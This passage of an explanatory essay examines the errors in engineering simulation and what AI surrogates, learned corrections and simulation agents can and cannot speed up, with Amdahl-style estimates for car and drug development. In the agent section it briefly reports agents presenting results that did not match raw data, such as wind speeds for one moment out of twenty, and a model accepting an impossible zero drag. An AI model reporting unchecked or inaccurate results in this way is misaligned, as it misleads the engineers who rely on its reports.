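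But many errors also go unreported because they do no harm. Without the Sleipner accident, Shell might never have learned of the mistake in Draugen's base, and a large safety margin can hide an error for a product's whole life. Ground tests exposed miscalculations in the wings of the A380 and 787 before anyone was hurt, so people mostly remember these errors as delays. Leaving out harmless errors makes simulation look more reliable than it is, and there is no good way to tell which omission matters more.

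Even in official records, whether an event appears as a failure can depend on how the organization labels it. NASA called Starliner's 2019 flight a "high visibility close call", a label it had used only about 24 times since 2004. It did not formally declare the 2024 flight a mishap until February 2026. Investigators had recommended that classification partly so that the flight would appear in the agency's mishap databases.

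The published cases can't show which kind of failure is most common. Suppose an industry has fifty errors in model set-up and one failure between parts, but publishes only one of each. Readers may conclude that the two kinds are equally common.

A meaningful failure rate for simulation requires a complete set of predictions, recorded before anyone knows the results. Euro NCAP could calculate such a rate from the predictions that carmakers submit before its sled tests. The rate would cover only crashes similar to those tests, and it would depend on how much error Euro NCAP counted as a failure.

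## What does AI change in engineering simulation?

AI can make a simulation faster, correct its errors, or do the work of the engineer who runs it. A surrogate model trained on past simulations returns an approximate answer in seconds. A model trained on measurements can estimate how far a simulation is from reality and adjust the result. AI agents, language models that can write files and run programs, now prepare and run simulations, interpret the results, and write some of the software.

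These contributions affect different kinds of error. A surrogate saves computing time but adds a small error. A correction learned from measurements can reduce model-form error, at least for designs like those measured. An agent may prevent or introduce set-up mistakes like the one that sank Sleipner A.

### A fast copy of a simulation

Car designers may compare the drag of hundreds of body shapes, and a single detailed airflow simulation can take hours. A neural surrogate can predict the pressure on the car's surface in milliseconds to seconds, according to *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026).

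A surrogate trained only on simulations inherits their model-form error. Suppose a wing's true maximum lift coefficient is 2.50, but a RANS simulation gives 2.80, which is 12% too high and a plausible error near the stall. A surrogate within 1% of the simulation will predict between 2.77 and 2.83, or 11 to 13% above the true value. Its developers could correctly report an error of at most 1%, because they measured it against the simulation.

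Matching the simulation more closely doesn't correct the simulation's own error. A surrogate within 0.1% of the simulation would still predict 11.9 to 12.1% too much lift, and running it more times wouldn't change that. The aircraft would still need to fly about 6% faster than expected to leave the ground.

Speed can improve accuracy indirectly, though. A company might have enough computing time to run large eddy simulation on a few hundred wings, but not on every design it considers. A surrogate trained on those simulations could be more accurate than running RANS on every design.

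*Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025) describes a partial exception to the rule that a surrogate inherits error, in which learned models are more accurate than the solver that produced their training data. This can happen when the solver makes numerical errors, for example because its grid is coarse, and the network does not reproduce them all. The paper gives no reason to expect a network to supply physics that the solver's equations leave out.

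### Speed-ups and weak baselines

Many published speed-ups are much less impressive than they look. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, but 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline.

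McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair comparison. Researchers must compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be efficient for the problem.

The first condition matters because any solver runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. In a three-dimensional flow simulation, doubling the width of the cells leaves an eighth as many and usually lets the solver take time steps twice as long, which cuts the computation to a sixteenth. Doubling the width again cuts the computation to 1/256 of the original. A researcher who compares a rough neural network with a very fine simulation may therefore report a speed-up of several hundred times, even though the standard solver could have achieved the same speed-up with a coarser grid.

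McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the machine-learning method. They chose mostly highly cited papers about simple shapes in one or two dimensions, where very efficient standard solvers exist, so the result may not apply to the flow around a whole car.

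That review covers an earlier generation of methods, but newer work supports much of its criticism and also reports some successes. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) compared neural networks with well-designed standard solvers on three problems. The networks were substantially faster on all three at low to moderate accuracy, but could not compete on any of them at higher accuracy. The comparison favours the networks because it leaves out the computation needed to train them.

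How much time a surrogate saves also depends on the difficulty of the problem. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) timed a surrogate and a solver on the same graphics processor for ten tasks. The solver was clearly faster on six, by up to 36 times, and two were nearly tied. The surrogate was faster on the remaining two, by factors of 3.0 and 2.6. It took between 7 and 15 milliseconds per step on every task, while the solver took between 0.2 and 44.5, so the surrogate was useful only where the solver was slow. Surrogates are therefore more promising for industrial simulations that take hours than for the small problems on which researchers often test them.

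Engineers also have to recover the cost of building the surrogate. If the training simulations and the training itself cost T, an ordinary simulation costs s and a surrogate's answer costs q, the surrogate pays for itself after

N = T / (s − q)

uses. The surrogates in the study by Nerrise and colleagues learned from 436 simulated cars. If a company had to run all 436 itself, the surrogate would have to replace at least that many further simulations before it saved any computing. A company that already has the simulations from earlier projects would break even much sooner.

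Sometimes N, the number of uses needed to make up for the computation used in training, is impractically large. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) re-ran a published neural method against a standard finite element solver. N was about 16 million when only the network's own calculation was counted. When the whole job was counted, no number of uses would have made up for the training.

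A surrogate that replaces only part of a simulation is also limited by that part's share of the running time. If the part takes 30% of the running time, eliminating it makes the whole simulation only 1/0.70 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) tested such a replacement in a full production code at equal accuracy and got no speed-up. It found no published case in which replacing a minor part of a simulation had measurably shortened the whole run.

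The baseline problem also affects structural design. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) examined programs that decide where to put material in a part. Machine learning's claimed speed advantages shrank in the problems it re-ran, once it separated the effects of differences in hardware, software and result quality.

Companies that sell this technology also advertise large speedups. An NVIDIA blog post from October 2025 had the phrase "accelerating engineering by 500x" in its headline. To judge such a figure, a reader needs to know whether a test supports it, which solver NVIDIA used for comparison, at what accuracy, and whether the time included training and preparing the shapes.

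### Unfamiliar cars

Surrogates also have a validated domain, and it can be narrow. Nerrise and colleagues, most of whom work at Siemens, tested five surrogates trained on simulations of one family of saloon cars. The tests used four other collections of simulations: a wider range of road cars, quarter-scale SUVs, and two sets of simple car-like blocks that researchers use to study airflow. For each collection, they then retrained the surrogates on ten simulations from it and tested them again.

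| Surrogate | Pressure error on the original cars | On the other four collections, untrained | After ten new simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoTransolver | 4% | 74–127% | 8–24% |
| Transolver | 4% | 73–104% | 10–26% |
| DoMINO | 19% | 69–152% | 12–30% |
| GINO | 27% | 58–104% | 24–49% |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 28% | 90–204% | 12–32% |

On this measure, a model that predicted zero pressure everywhere would have an error of 100%. The surrogates did worse than that in 9 of the 20 combinations. The errors came partly from the unfamiliar shapes and partly from differences between the collections in solver, turbulence model and air speed. An engineer using someone else's surrogate could easily face all of these changes at once.

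Training on ten new simulations helped a lot, but the original training often added little. Retraining an existing surrogate gave a lower error than training a new one on the same ten simulations in only 17 of 40 comparisons of pressure and friction. Retraining also made surrogates less accurate on the cars they had first learned. Transolver's error on those cars, for example, rose from 4% to 35% after it was retrained on the wider range of road cars. Including some of the original simulations in the retraining kept that error to about 10%.

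Similarity of shape did not reliably predict whether retraining would work. The SUVs were closer in shape to the original cars than the simple blocks were, yet the original training helped no more often with the SUVs. An ordinary solver at least applies the same equations to every shape, but a neural network is not guaranteed to follow those equations outside its training data.

Changing the grid can make a neural network less accurate even when the shape stays the same. Developers of neural operators, a type of neural network, had hoped to train them on coarse grids and use them on finer ones. *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia et al., 2026) found that these networks were inaccurate at resolutions they had not been trained on. Training on several resolutions together made them more robust.

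### Corrections learned from measurements

To reduce model-form error, a model needs information from outside the simulation. A common approach is to write

measurement = simulation + discrepancy + measurement error,

and to train a model to predict the discrepancy from the design and the conditions. Engineers then add the predicted discrepancy to the simulation's result for a new design. The Livermore team did something related before the 2022 ignition shot, when it used measurements of earlier shots to adjust its forecast.

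Suppose a company has tested three wings and found that its simulation overestimated their maximum lift by 10%, 12% and 14%. In this simple case, the company can correct each new result by dividing it by 1.12. For similar wings, this reduces the error from 10 to 14% to less than 2% in either direction.

Now suppose the next wing stalls in a different way, and the simulation is only 3% too high. Dividing by 1.12 makes the answer 8% too low, which is worse than no correction. A neural network could learn a more complicated pattern than a single factor, but data from three wings would not be enough to determine which pattern was right.

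A learned correction is a flexible form of calibration. Engineers have to test it on measurements held back from training, preferably from whole designs the model has not seen. Testing it on random readings held back from the three wings used in training shows only that the model can fill gaps between readings on those wings.

### Weather forecasting

Learned models have had their clearest success in weather forecasting. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised processor. In its developers' tests, GraphCast was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre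 put its own learned model into operation alongside the physics-based one in February 2025.

This is evidence that a learned model can predict a complicated flow of air better than a simulation that solves physical equations. But weather forecasters have far more data than most engineers. GraphCast learned from about 57,000 snapshots of the whole atmosphere, one for every six hours from 1979 to 2017. The car surrogates learned from 436 simulations and no measurements.

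Those weather records come partly from a simulation. Meteorologists use a physics-based model to combine readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. GraphCast may have learned some of that model's errors, but the readings kept correcting the model, so the training data stayed close to the real weather.

Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right. A centre that issues two global forecasts a day can check about 730 a year, each at thousands of places, so users will soon know if a new model is worse in some region or season. An aircraft maker, by contrast, may test only one full-size wing to breaking point in a programme.

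The atmosphere also stays much the same from one forecast to the next, with the same mountains, the same oceans and the Earth's same rotation, whereas engineers often want a prediction because they have changed the object.

Even the weather models perform poorly on conditions unlike those in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing all category 3 to 5 hurricanes and typhoons from FourCastNet's training data. The model could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, but its forecasts of ordinary weather were about as good as before, so an average score over ordinary days would have hidden the failure. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the model still had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

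Some engineering fields come closer to these conditions. A chip factory measures huge numbers of nearly identical transistors, and a company that runs many similar engines or turbines can compare predictions with sensor readings every day. Learned models should do best in these fields and have more difficulty with the first example of a new design.

### Agents that run simulations

The best AI agents can now set up and run standard simulations reliably. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) gave twelve models 14 tasks in Ansys Fluent, a commercial CFD program, and 14 in OpenFOAM, a free one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved all 28 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 25. The OpenFOAM results had to pass demanding checks, such as graders restarting their own solver from the submitted solution to see whether it changed.

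Most of the tasks were textbook cases, such as flow through a pipe or around a cylinder, and the instructions specified the important settings. The agents had to carry out the instructions in the software, but seldom had to decide which physics to include.

Some weaker models failed to act on obvious signs of error. In one Fluent task, three models requested a cylinder's drag without selecting its surface. Two of them checked the value and got zero, which is impossible for a cylinder in moving air. Kimi K3 went back, selected the surface and solved the task. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that the zero was "not a credible total cylinder drag", but concluded that its settings were correct and gave a wrong answer.

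Simulation agents no longer seem to need much specialised software around them. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tested general coding agents on 110 OpenFOAM tasks from FoamBench. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, solved 96.4%, compared with a published 88.2% for a specialised system. Requiring the agent to read a relevant tutorial raised its score from 80.9% to 96.4%, while telling it to reflect on its work made no difference.

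The comparison with the specialised system may not be exact. Shi and Zhang counted a task as solved if the computed flow was close enough to a reference solution. But *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 88.2% as the share of cases that ran successfully, which is an easier standard.

An AI agent can finish a simulation without producing an acceptable result. In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 100 harder OpenFOAM tasks, including supersonic jets, collapsing bubbles and rotating pumps. They checked whether each simulation finished, was numerically sound, and gave an acceptable value for the quantity the user wanted. Their own agent finished 72 simulations, but only 6 passed all three checks. Three rival agents finished between 8 and 27 each, and none of their simulations passed all three checks.

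Qu and colleagues found a similar gap in simulations of wind around buildings. A basic agent delivered the required files and records on 28 of 30 tasks, but a scorer could confirm at least some of its reported numbers from the raw output on only 6. They then added automatic checks that ran as the agent worked and compared its settings with the task's requirements and its reported numbers with the raw data. With these checks, the scorer could confirm at least some numbers on 17 tasks, and the agent needed fewer steps on average. In one task, a check showed that the agent had reported wind speeds for a single moment when the raw data covered twenty.

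Both groups used small, cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so their results probably understate what the best models can do. The results still show why a completed run is a poor measure of success. If a file is missing, the program reports an error, and an agent can read the message and fix the problem. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found agents much less able to deal with errors that produce no message, such as an obstacle the grid does not represent properly.

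Leading models also have trouble with longer engineering jobs. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested seven of them on 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs, covering design, simulation, manufacturing and electronics. The best scored 44.7 out of 100. Across all seven models, only 3.6% of runs succeeded on tasks that needed several programs. Engineers regularly move a shape from a drawing program to a simulation and back, so an agent that is excellent in one program may still need a lot of supervision.

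Agents can write simulation software as well as use it. In December 2025, *FEM-Bench* found that language models could reproduce many basic finite element routines but struggled with buckling, large deformations and writing tests that catch faulty code. The models it tested are now a year old. In one OpenFOAM task in *OSWorld-Science*, agents could write their own solver for an electrically heated solid, and nine of the twelve models passed.

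Writing simulation code may become one of AI's most useful contributions, because a computer can do much of the verification without a physical test. An agent can check a new program against exact solutions, including ones invented for the purpose, as Schwer recommends. It can then revise the code until the errors shrink at the right rate as the mesh is refined. Agents could also adapt old codes to graphics processors, which Alonso expected to make large eddy simulation much cheaper. That would give engineers faster answers without the extra error that a surrogate model adds.

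AI doesn't make validation easier in the same way. The tests of agents described here mostly compare the agents' results with reference calculations or known formulas. An agent with a perfect score can do what a competent simulation engineer does, but if both use a turbulence model that fails near stall, both will get the same wrong answer.

### Right calculations, wrong premises

The strongest models are now very good at calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem, and 46 without it. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that Qu and colleagues used for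 their wind simulations, solved 27 with web search.

One problem was to find the size of disturbances in air or water flowing over a flat plate, which required a numerical simulation of the flow. Such calculations are close to engineering work, and a model that does them correctly could catch many mistakes. It could certainly have worked out the force on Sleipner A's wall by hand.

Each problem, however, included the assumptions the model needed. Chandra and colleagues point out that a well-defined calculation comes late in research, after physicists have built a theory, chosen a question and worked out how to answer it. In engineering, someone also has to establish that the assumptions describe the actual part. A model given a load, a length and a rigid wall can calculate the bracket's droop without error, but its answer will be wrong for the actual bracket if the plaster gives way.

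The one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed with web access ran in the opposite direction, from a curve to an equation that would produce it. This resembles an engineer's task of working out from measurements what physics a simulation has left out. None of the five models solved the problem. This is weak evidence of a general limitation, because it was a single problem and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involved some play on the wording. Many equations can also fit the same curve, in which case reasoning can't identify the right one without more data.

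A capable AI model can still help with premises, such as the assumption that a wall is perfectly rigid. Real walls never are, so the model may calculate how much the droop would change if this one moved, and suggest measuring the movement at the screws. If the calculation shows that the wall's movement would hardly affect the droop, the engineer can skip that measurement and make a more important one instead.

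## How much could AI shorten the cycle of design and test?

Even if AI could do all of an engineer's calculations instantly, the engineer would still have to wait while a workshop made the parts and a laboratory tested them. The time AI can save therefore depends on how much of the design-test cycle is physical work.

Suppose building and testing take a share p of the cycle, and AI makes everything else s times as fast. The whole cycle then becomes faster by a factor of

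1 / (p + (1 − p)/s).

This formula, called Amdahl's law in computer science, also explains why replacing a minor part of a simulation with a neural surrogate saves little time.

If building and testing take 40% of the cycle and AI makes the rest ten times as fast, the other 60% shrinks to 6%. The new cycle takes 46% as long as the old one, so it is about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant design would make the cycle only 2.5 times as fast (1/0.40). If building and testing take just 10%, tenfold faster design makes the cycle about 5.3 times as fast, and instant design would make it 10 times as fast.

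### Development time for cars and drugs

*Racing to EV production*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, compares how long carmakers in China take to develop a car. New makers of electric cars spend about 10 months on styling and design validation, 5 on engineering, tooling and testing, and 9 on industrialization, which gets the car into production. Mass-market carmakers spend about 28, 7 and 10 months on the same stages. McKinsey calls the figures directional.

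A new drug takes much longer to develop. According to *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, discovery takes 4.5 years on average, preclinical testing 1 year, clinical trials 6.5 years, and submission to launch 1.5 years. For 2011 to 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 9.2 years for clinical trials and 1.3 years for approval.

The table shows what happens if AI makes the first stage ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. For drugs, the first stage is discovery. The last row combines the newer figures for trials and approval with the older ones for discovery and preclinical testing.

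| Product | First stage | Everything after it | Share p | Gain if s = 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, new electric-car maker | 10 months | 14 months | 58% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Car, mass-market maker | 28 months | 17 months | 38% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Car, sports-car maker | 25 months | 23 months | 48% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Car, premium maker | 23 months | 30 months | 57% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Drug, older figures | 4.5 years | 9 years | 67% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
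| Drug, newer figures | 4.5 years | 11.5 years | 72% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

These gains are rough estimates, because the stages don't separate desk work from physical work. Car engineers do plenty of desk work after the first stage. If AI also made engineering, tooling and testing ten times as fast, the gain would be a factor of 2.3 for the new electric-car makers and 3.3 for mass-market makers. But drug discovery involves a lot of laboratory work, so computing alone is unlikely to make it ten times as fast.

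The new electric-car makers finish 21 months sooner than mass-market makers, and 18 of those months come from the first stage. They have already shortened that stage, so they have less to gain from faster design. Carscoops (2026), citing Bloomberg, also reports a modest industry forecast: a Chinese engineering firm and the national carmakers' association think AI could help cut the typical Chinese cycle from about two years to 18 months. If all six months came from the first stage, that stage would have to run 2.5 times as fast.

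### Shortening the physical work

The formula treats physical work as fixed, but AI might shorten that too. If a project needs k times as many cycles as before, and building and testing become t times as fast, the gain is

1 / (k × (p/t + (1 − p)/s)).

In the example where p is 40% and s is 10, the gain is 2.2. Halving the number of cycles raises it to 4.3, making the physical work twice as fast raises it to 3.8, and doing both raises it to 7.7. Making the design work a hundred times as fast instead of ten would raise it only to 2.5.

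Better predictions can reduce the number of cycles, because the first prototype is more likely to work. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* estimates that carmakers could halve the number of physical prototypes by making full use of virtual testing. Chinese carmakers already do 65% of their testing virtually, compared with 40 to 50% in other regions. The article credits smarter testing and development with saving 9 to 11 months, more than any other change it considers. Faster tooling, such as polymer moulds for small batches of test parts, saves another 1 to 4 months.

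For drugs, the equivalent would be fewer failed candidates. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed. Suppose one in ten candidates entering trials reaches patients. If AI raised that to one in five, companies would need to test half as many candidates for each approved drug, though each trial would take as long as before. Asimov Press also points out that AI needs rich data from human patients before it can propose much better candidates, so some trials have to come first.

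Running tests in parallel helps when engineers want to know how often a part fails. Thirty shelf brackets on thirty rigs take no longer to test than one. But a day-long test doesn't show what happens to a bracket loaded for a month, however many brackets are tested. Engineers can speed up some kinds of ageing with heat or heavier loads, but they then need a model to relate the result to ordinary use, and that model has also been validated only for certain conditions.

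A more informative test can also make a later one unnecessary, as the measurements from the A380's broken wing did for Airbus.

AI can also increase the number of cycles if it leads engineers to try designs outside the validated domain. Suppose each design has a probability f of failing its test and needing another full cycle. The average number of cycles is then 1/(1 − f), which is two when f is 50%. In the example, two of the faster cycles take 2 × 46% = 92% as long as one old cycle. A company whose cautious designs used to pass first time would therefore save only 8% of its time, though it might end up with a better product. Even a local fault can take months to fix. Boeing needed six months to reinforce and retest the 787's wing join.

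### The temptation to drop tests

Dropping tests saves more time than speeding up design. In the same example, skipping four fifths of the physical work would raise the gain from 2.2 to 1/(0.08 + 0.06), or about 7.1.

Some Chinese carmakers have cut their physical testing by about 80%. China Daily's *'Fast-track' NEVs face tighter grip over safety flaws* (2026) reports that one maker of new-energy vehicles (electric cars and plug-in hybrids) did only 2,000 of 10,000 door-handle tests physically and simulated the rest. Experts told the newspaper that some carmakers carry out just 20% of the required physical tests.

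Zhu Xichan, a professor of automotive engineering at Tongji University, said complaints about rust in quickly developed cars often come from skipped humidity and corrosion tests. Many owners of one brand reported leaks in the air suspension this summer, during a heatwave in Chongqing with temperatures above 40°C. These reports do not show that simulations gave wrong answers, because a company that skips a corrosion test may not have simulated corrosion either.

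Tight schedules create pressure to cut testing. Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026) says some Chinese companies have cut car development to around 18 months and have tried for 12. Wang Xianbin of Gasgoo's research institute said this leaves some suppliers three or four months to develop and check their parts. When a project is still late after every other cut, Wang said, "the only knife left to use is on verification", meaning testing.

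In October 2026 four Chinese government departments proposed requiring at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability tests and at least a year of environmental tests covering two winters and one summer, according to Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026). Public consultation ran until 10 November, and the draft would apply to new models submitted from January 2027. A car that covers 1,000 kilometres a day can finish the distance in a month, but the environmental tests would still take at least a year because they depend on the seasons.

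If the year of tests had to begin after the design work ended, a 24-month cycle could become at most twice as fast. The real limit is probably looser, because carmakers can test early versions while they finish the design. The draft also allows off-season tests and climate chambers, which can save time, but someone first has to show that they are at least as effective as road tests. Carmakers would still have to use real vehicles where conditions are hard to reproduce.

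### Can thinking replace experiments?

Much bolder forecasts assume that AI will become far more capable than it is today. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a century of technological progress in a decade is "more likely than not". It expects this after AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that human researchers do, a point it thinks AI will likely reach within two decades.

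Forethought estimates that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century's progress. It rounds this up to 1,000 and then multiplies by ten, to 10,000, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

The result depends heavily on that extra factor of ten, which is based on the assumption that enough thinking can make up for slow experiments. Under the speed-up formula, it cannot. If building and testing take 40% of a cycle, they must become at least four times as fast for the whole cycle to become ten times as fast, even if design is instant. For drugs, physical work and approval take 67% of the cycle and would have to become nearly seven times as fast.

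Forethought gives several reasons to expect such savings. AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put enormous effort into designing the most useful experiments. Companies would have strong incentives to invest in more equipment, and later in robots to run it. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe a sequence in which AI first directs human workers and machines later reproduce themselves.

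Forethought also argues that overall progress depends on the average field, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not. This is a fair point about technology as a whole, but it applies less to any single product. An airliner needs all of its parts and approvals, so the slowest of them determines when it can enter service.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the same arithmetic in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, most of it spent in the shop. But they argue that a good enough thinker would also find ways to shorten the hour in the shop. It might realize that old data already contain the answer,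 find a quicker test, combine several tests in one, or run many unreliable tests side by side. It might also build something that works whichever of its guesses is right.

Engineers have done several of these things. The James Webb Space Telescope's mirror is adjustable, so they did not have to predict its shape exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares give the similar example of the first GPS satellites, which could run their clocks with or without Einstein's correction. This approach works when flexibility has few drawbacks, but an aircraft strong enough to allow for every possible error in the strength calculation would carry extra weight on every flight.

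Past accidents give mixed support to the idea that old data often contain the answer. More thought could have exposed the error in the forces calculated for Sleipner A, but Columbia's engineers had no measurements of foam hitting a carbon panel. A better thinker might have noticed this gap and asked for an impact test years earlier, which would have helped greatly, but the test would still have been necessary.

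Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. Scientists did most of the mapping in its last two years, with improved methods and equipment. The project shows how much faster measurements can become, but scientists still had to make them. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of space probes does show that engineers think harder when experiments are expensive. But engineers also test what they can on the ground, as they did with the Curiosity rover's heat shield.

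Yudkowsky and Soares imagine minds that think 10,000 times as fast as people. None of these cases shows what such minds could achieve, but together they suggest that the time saved would be greatest where the physics is known and the measurements already exist.

### The limits of calculating materials

Materials are a good test of how far known physics can go, because in principle the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave, determines almost everything about them. The pseudonymous physicist titotal explains in *AI is not taking over material science (for now)* that the equation is less useful in practice because the number of terms in an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

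Physicists therefore use approximations. The most common, density functional theory, calculates how densely the electrons are packed at each point instead of following each electron individually. It can handle hundreds of atoms, but even the best methods that are practical to run can give errors of 10% or more in the band gap, a property that strongly affects how a semiconductor conducts electricity and absorbs light. Most calculations also describe a pure material at absolute zero, whereas a real component is warm and contains impurities.

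The approximations cause model-form error even though physicists know the missing physics. AI could reduce that error by finding better approximations, but the results so far are mixed. Google DeepMind published one found with AI in 2021. When other researchers tested it on a wider set of materials, it was fairly accurate for about 70% and produced no result for the other 30%.

Machine learning has been much more successful at predicting the forces between atoms. Models trained on detailed calculations let researchers run on a laptop some studies that used to need a supercomputer. These models are surrogates, so they inherit the errors of those calculations.

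titotal doesn't show that better approximations are impossible. At the conference the report describes, one group had reduced the average error in the band gap to 0.07 electronvolts without using machine learning, so accuracy is still improving. AI that is much better at mathematics than today's physicists might improve it much further. But nobody can assume so in advance, and a plan that depends on predicting a new material exactly could fail for this reason alone.

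*The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* argues that proteins have convenient properties that materials lack. This matters because optimists often point to AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's chain of amino acids largely determines its shape. But two pieces of steel with the same composition can differ greatly in strength because one cooled faster, so an engineer can't tell from a material's formula how strong the part will be.

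### Who allows the experiments?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect both institutions and physics to limit the pace. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved by trying something, collecting the results and trying again. AlphaZero needed only a few hours because its games were simulated and its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put them into harder traffic only after the cars had proved safe enough in easier traffic.

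Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever a product is hard to simulate and errors are costly, and they doubt that societies will, or should, let companies rapidly scale up experiments on people. Both points apply to drug regulation. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that a model's prediction, however sophisticated, is not evidence that a drug will help patients.

But the delays can be shortened. The FDA's acceptance of simulated diabetes patients reportedly saved years, and the European weather centre began using its own learned model about two years after GraphCast appeared. Both institutions had plenty of measurements and a safeguard in case the model was wrong. Doctors supervised the patients in the human trials, and the weather centre kept running its physics-based forecast.

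In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still argues that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break, such as AI systems that improve their own successors. Ajeya Cotra, who debated Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, expects such a break. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

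Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds it plausible that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. It objects that such forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult each technology is to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and estimating how long development would take. The car calculation above is a crude version of this. If AI did all the styling and design validation instantly, the new electric-car makers would still need 14 months.

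A sound calculation can show that something is possible long before anyone builds it. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He was right, but it took another 41 years for a rocket to reach space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples, and that such studies are better at finding a plausible route than at giving a date. An estimate of the date has to include time for failed prototypes, which is hard to predict before anyone has built one.

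### Chips or airliners?

These forecasts seem to contradict each other partly because they concern different products. Forethought's reasoning suits products such as computer chips and insulin algorithms, where many designs can share the same validation work. AI should speed up this kind of work the most, though chip designers still have to wait for the factory to make their chips.

Airliners fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. Each new wing differs from the last, a failure can kill hundreds of people, and flight tests alone take 12 to 18 months. New reactors and most new drugs are similar. A modified version of an old design is more like a chip, since regulators may accept calculations based on earlier tests. AI could therefore produce a rapid series of variants of certified aircraft but do much less to speed up the first aircraft of a new type.

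Cars fall between the two. Electric-car makers save time by carrying over components from one model to the next, which keeps much of a new car within the validated domain. Gasgoo reported that a director of SAIC, a large Chinese carmaker, told a forum the company expects to develop software in 6 to 8 months and whole vehicles in 18 to 20. Carmakers can also update the software after a car is sold, but an update can't repair a physical part such as a corroded bracket.

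### Many cheap experiments

AI could let engineers rely on simulation for more products, as they do for chips, by running enough cheap experiments to widen the range of conditions over which simulations have been validated. In a self-driving laboratory, robots make and measure samples while an algorithm chooses what to try next. One such laboratory, BERTHA, develops materials that absorb sunlight for solar cells. According to Uppsala University's *AI opens new possibilities in materials science* (2025), BERTHA lets researchers automate experiments and optimize them as they run.

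A simple robotic test rig could screw 100 shelf brackets a day into different walls and load each one. In a month it would test 3,000, and if none failed, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about one in a thousand on the failure rate. The tests might also show that some screws creep out of plaster.

But the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Five variables with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which the robot could test in less than three days. Ten variables give 59,049, which would take more than a year and a half. An algorithm can skip combinations whose results it can predict, and it saves the most time when small changes in the design cause small changes in the results. If a bracket fails only with one kind of screw in one kind of wall, the algorithm may skip that combination and miss the failure.

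Software can also predict new materials faster than laboratories can test them. GNoME, a Google project that titotal describes, used machine learning and density functional theory to list 2.2 million materials predicted to be stable. A laboratory that made and measured 100 a day would need 60 years to test them all. Researchers would first have to sort the list with better simulations. Many entries also lack instructions for making the material.

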